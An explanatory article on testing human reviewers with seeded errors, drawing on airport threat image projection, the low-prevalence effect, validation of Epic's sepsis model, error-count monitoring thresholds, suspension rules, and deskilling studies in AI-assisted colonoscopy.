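In a small test, Carla might catch all 20 errors in a group, which would make z infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a half to the count and one to the total, giving 20.5/21, or 98 percent. Analysts who use the model also assume that a reviewer treats every case the same way. A reviewer who studies half the files and approves the rest unread will seem to have poor judgment, when the real problem is that they didn't read half the files.

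### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports already test people this way. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules say that screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

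Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88 percent of the fake threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of images of bags. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes could score well without being good at finding real weapons. Similarly, doctors could recognise a seeded pneumonia case as a test from a three-year-old date or an odd file number.

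The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100 percent.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

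Later research has repeated the finding in many tasks, including reading mammograms, examining skin lesions and spotting driving hazards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of the game Airport Scanner found 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

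Part of the explanation is that people need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they then make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, and they decide sooner that nothing is there.

Seeded errors may help by making errors less rare. In experiments by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*), students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding displays that always contained a T, and showing students where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

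But when students looked for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If this carries over to more complex work, seeding many asthma errors will make doctors better at catching those errors but may do little to help them catch a fault that nobody suspects.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. In the breast screening comparison, inserted test cases worked no better than having two people screen each image.

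Seeding errors also affects the detection rate it is meant to measure. If an algorithm errs in 1 percent of cases and seeded errors raise that to 5 percent, the test measures how well reviewers perform when 5 percent of outputs are wrong. The real detection rate may fall if an employer stops seeding after a good result, so seeding a few errors continuously is safer than testing reviewers once a year.

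### Keeping seeded cases harmless

A doctor who misses a seeded error must not send a real patient home. The organisation can prevent this and other harms with a few precautions:

- Use copies of closed cases, with names and other identifying details changed, and never alter the output on a live case.
- Block decisions on seeded cases from reaching the systems that order treatment, pay claims or contact families, and test the block before the first one goes out.
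- Tell the reviewer the truth as soon as they have decided. A caseworker who believes a seeded report might otherwise phone the police.
- Stop seeding when the queue is long. At six minutes each, the 300 cases in the pneumonia test take 30 hours of reviewers' time.
- Keep seeded cases out of performance statistics and training data, so that the next version of the algorithm does not learn from deliberate mistakes.
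- Tell staff that seeding happens and how managers will use the results.

Some work, such as visiting a home or questioning a teacher, cannot be done in a closed copy. Child welfare teams that do this work should practise on simulated cases, away from the live queue. Staff will then know they are being tested, so they will probably perform better than they do in their everyday work.

### Testing the algorithm at each site

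Reviewers who do well on seeded errors may still not notice that an algorithm is getting worse, and most physicians in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice because they can track changes across many patients. The first such check should come before launch, as the history of a widely used sepsis model shows.

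Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

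Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It did better than the original at all four, but its performance still varied widely.

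| Health system | AUC | Score cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis | Patients above the cut-off who got sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of the hospital's sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. Reviewers would have had no alert to check for the rest. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria before then, compared with 10 percent at Emory.

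The AUC also depends on how it is calculated. The AUCs in the table are based on whether the model flagged the patient at any time before sepsis began. When the researchers tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, Michigan's AUC fell to 0.75. Hospitals should ask a supplier which method it used.

These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. Untreated sepsis therefore never counted as a miss, and an alert could look correct partly because it had prompted those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after launch, which suggests this effect was small. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own patients, so a hospital that skips this step should not expect the same results.

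A silent trial avoids part of the problem. The hospital runs the algorithm on live patients without showing anyone the output, then compares its predictions with what happened. The trial has to run until it includes a useful number of bad outcomes. If 2.2 percent of visits involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, a hospital needs about 4,500 visits to observe 100 cases. At Oregon's rate of 7.1 percent, it needs about 1,400. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

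### Monitoring errors and overrides after launch

A site can pass this test and fail a year later, when it buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. The organisation therefore needs to count errors and overrides separately for each site and group.

Suppose a clinic handles 200 cases a month and the algorithm normally gets 5 percent wrong, or about 10. Chance alone will produce 7 errors in some months and 14 in others. A common rule is to investigate when the count is more than three standard deviations above normal. Here the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1, so the clinic would investigate at 20 or more errors.

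If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, the clinic has only about an even chance of reaching 20 errors in a given month. Counting over two months raises that chance to about 86 percent but delays the alarm, so small sites have to accept either late warnings or more false ones.

The limit must be strict because checking 10 groups at each of 50 sites means 500 comparisons a month. A test at the usual 5 percent level would raise about 25 false alarms a month, while the three-deviation rule would raise one or two if every group had 200 cases.

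Data on overrides are available sooner than data on outcomes. The seeded cases stay equally difficult while the algorithm's real performance changes, so they make overrides easier to interpret.

| Overrides of real cases at one site | Results on seeded cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Unchanged | The algorithm has got worse there |
| Rise | More false overrides | Reviewers have become readier to override |
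| Fall | Unchanged | The algorithm has improved, or the cases have got easier |
| Fall | Fewer errors caught | Reviewers are paying less attention |

### When outcomes arrive late or never

A hospital can't know the full number of patients readmitted within 30 days until 30 days after the last discharge. If it compares this month's incomplete count of errors with last year's complete counts, the algorithm can seem to be improving when it isn't. The hospital can correct for the delay if it knows how quickly errors usually come to light. If 60 percent normally do so within two weeks, then 6 known errors after two weeks suggest a total of about 10.

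Some outcomes are never observed. A lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a benefits office learns of a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals. If the office measured errors by counting appeals, the algorithm would look most accurate for people who don't know how to appeal. The office could instead take a random sample of refusals that a reviewer accepted and ask a second person to decide those cases without seeing the algorithm's output.

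Organisations can also watch the inputs, which are available immediately. If the share of patients with a missing oxygen reading jumps from 2 to 20 percent at one clinic, someone should phone the clinic that day. But these checks, like flags for unfamiliar inputs, miss a change that affects only the outcome.

### Deciding in advance when to switch it off

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results. Managers who have paid for an algorithm may be tempted to wait for another month of data before suspending it, so they should write the rules for suspension before launch. A hospital might adopt the following rules, with its own numbers.

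| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An essential input is missing | Give no score for that patient |
| 20 or more errors in 200 cases at one site | Investigate within two days and add a second reviewer there |
| The site's error rate is probably higher than that of staff working alone | Suspend the algorithm at that site |
| A wrong feature contributed to a death | Suspend it everywhere for patients with that feature |

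Whether a hospital suspends an algorithm should depend on how well its staff do without it. If staff get 12 percent of cases wrong on their own, suspending an algorithm whose error rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent would lead to more errors, although the hospital should still find out why the rate rose.

The rules should also name a person on each shift who can suspend the algorithm without asking permission. After a repair, the algorithm should pass the site test again before staff see its output, because a fix for one fault can introduce another.

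### Whether people can still work without it

Suspending an algorithm is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, it was active on some days and off on others.

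The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

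The drop of 6 percentage points in examinations without AI has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The drop may have other causes. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who says the extra work could have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

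The figures for examinations with AI also make loss of skill alone a less convincing explanation for the decline. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the software, they should have done about as well with it on as they did before. But they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, although that difference could be due to chance. Something that affected all examinations, such as the workload or the mix of patients, might explain part of the decline.

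Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
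| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors performed the examinations, since some did only a few in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline, if real, may be temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. A weakness of the Norwegian result is that the software did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

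van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published response to the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. The measurement is clearly worth doing, because a hospital that tracks only AI-assisted work will discover a loss of skill on the day the software fails.

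The evidence that practicing without AI maintains skill is weaker. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before. If they did lose skill, working without AI part of the time did not prevent it. Practice may maintain skill only with feedback, which routine examinations rarely provide because nobody tells the doctor about a growth that everyone missed.

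A hospital could instead test doctors on recorded examinations with known findings and immediately show them what they missed. No patient would go without AI during these sessions. But a recording tests only whether the doctor notices a growth on the screen, not whether they can steer the camera to find it.
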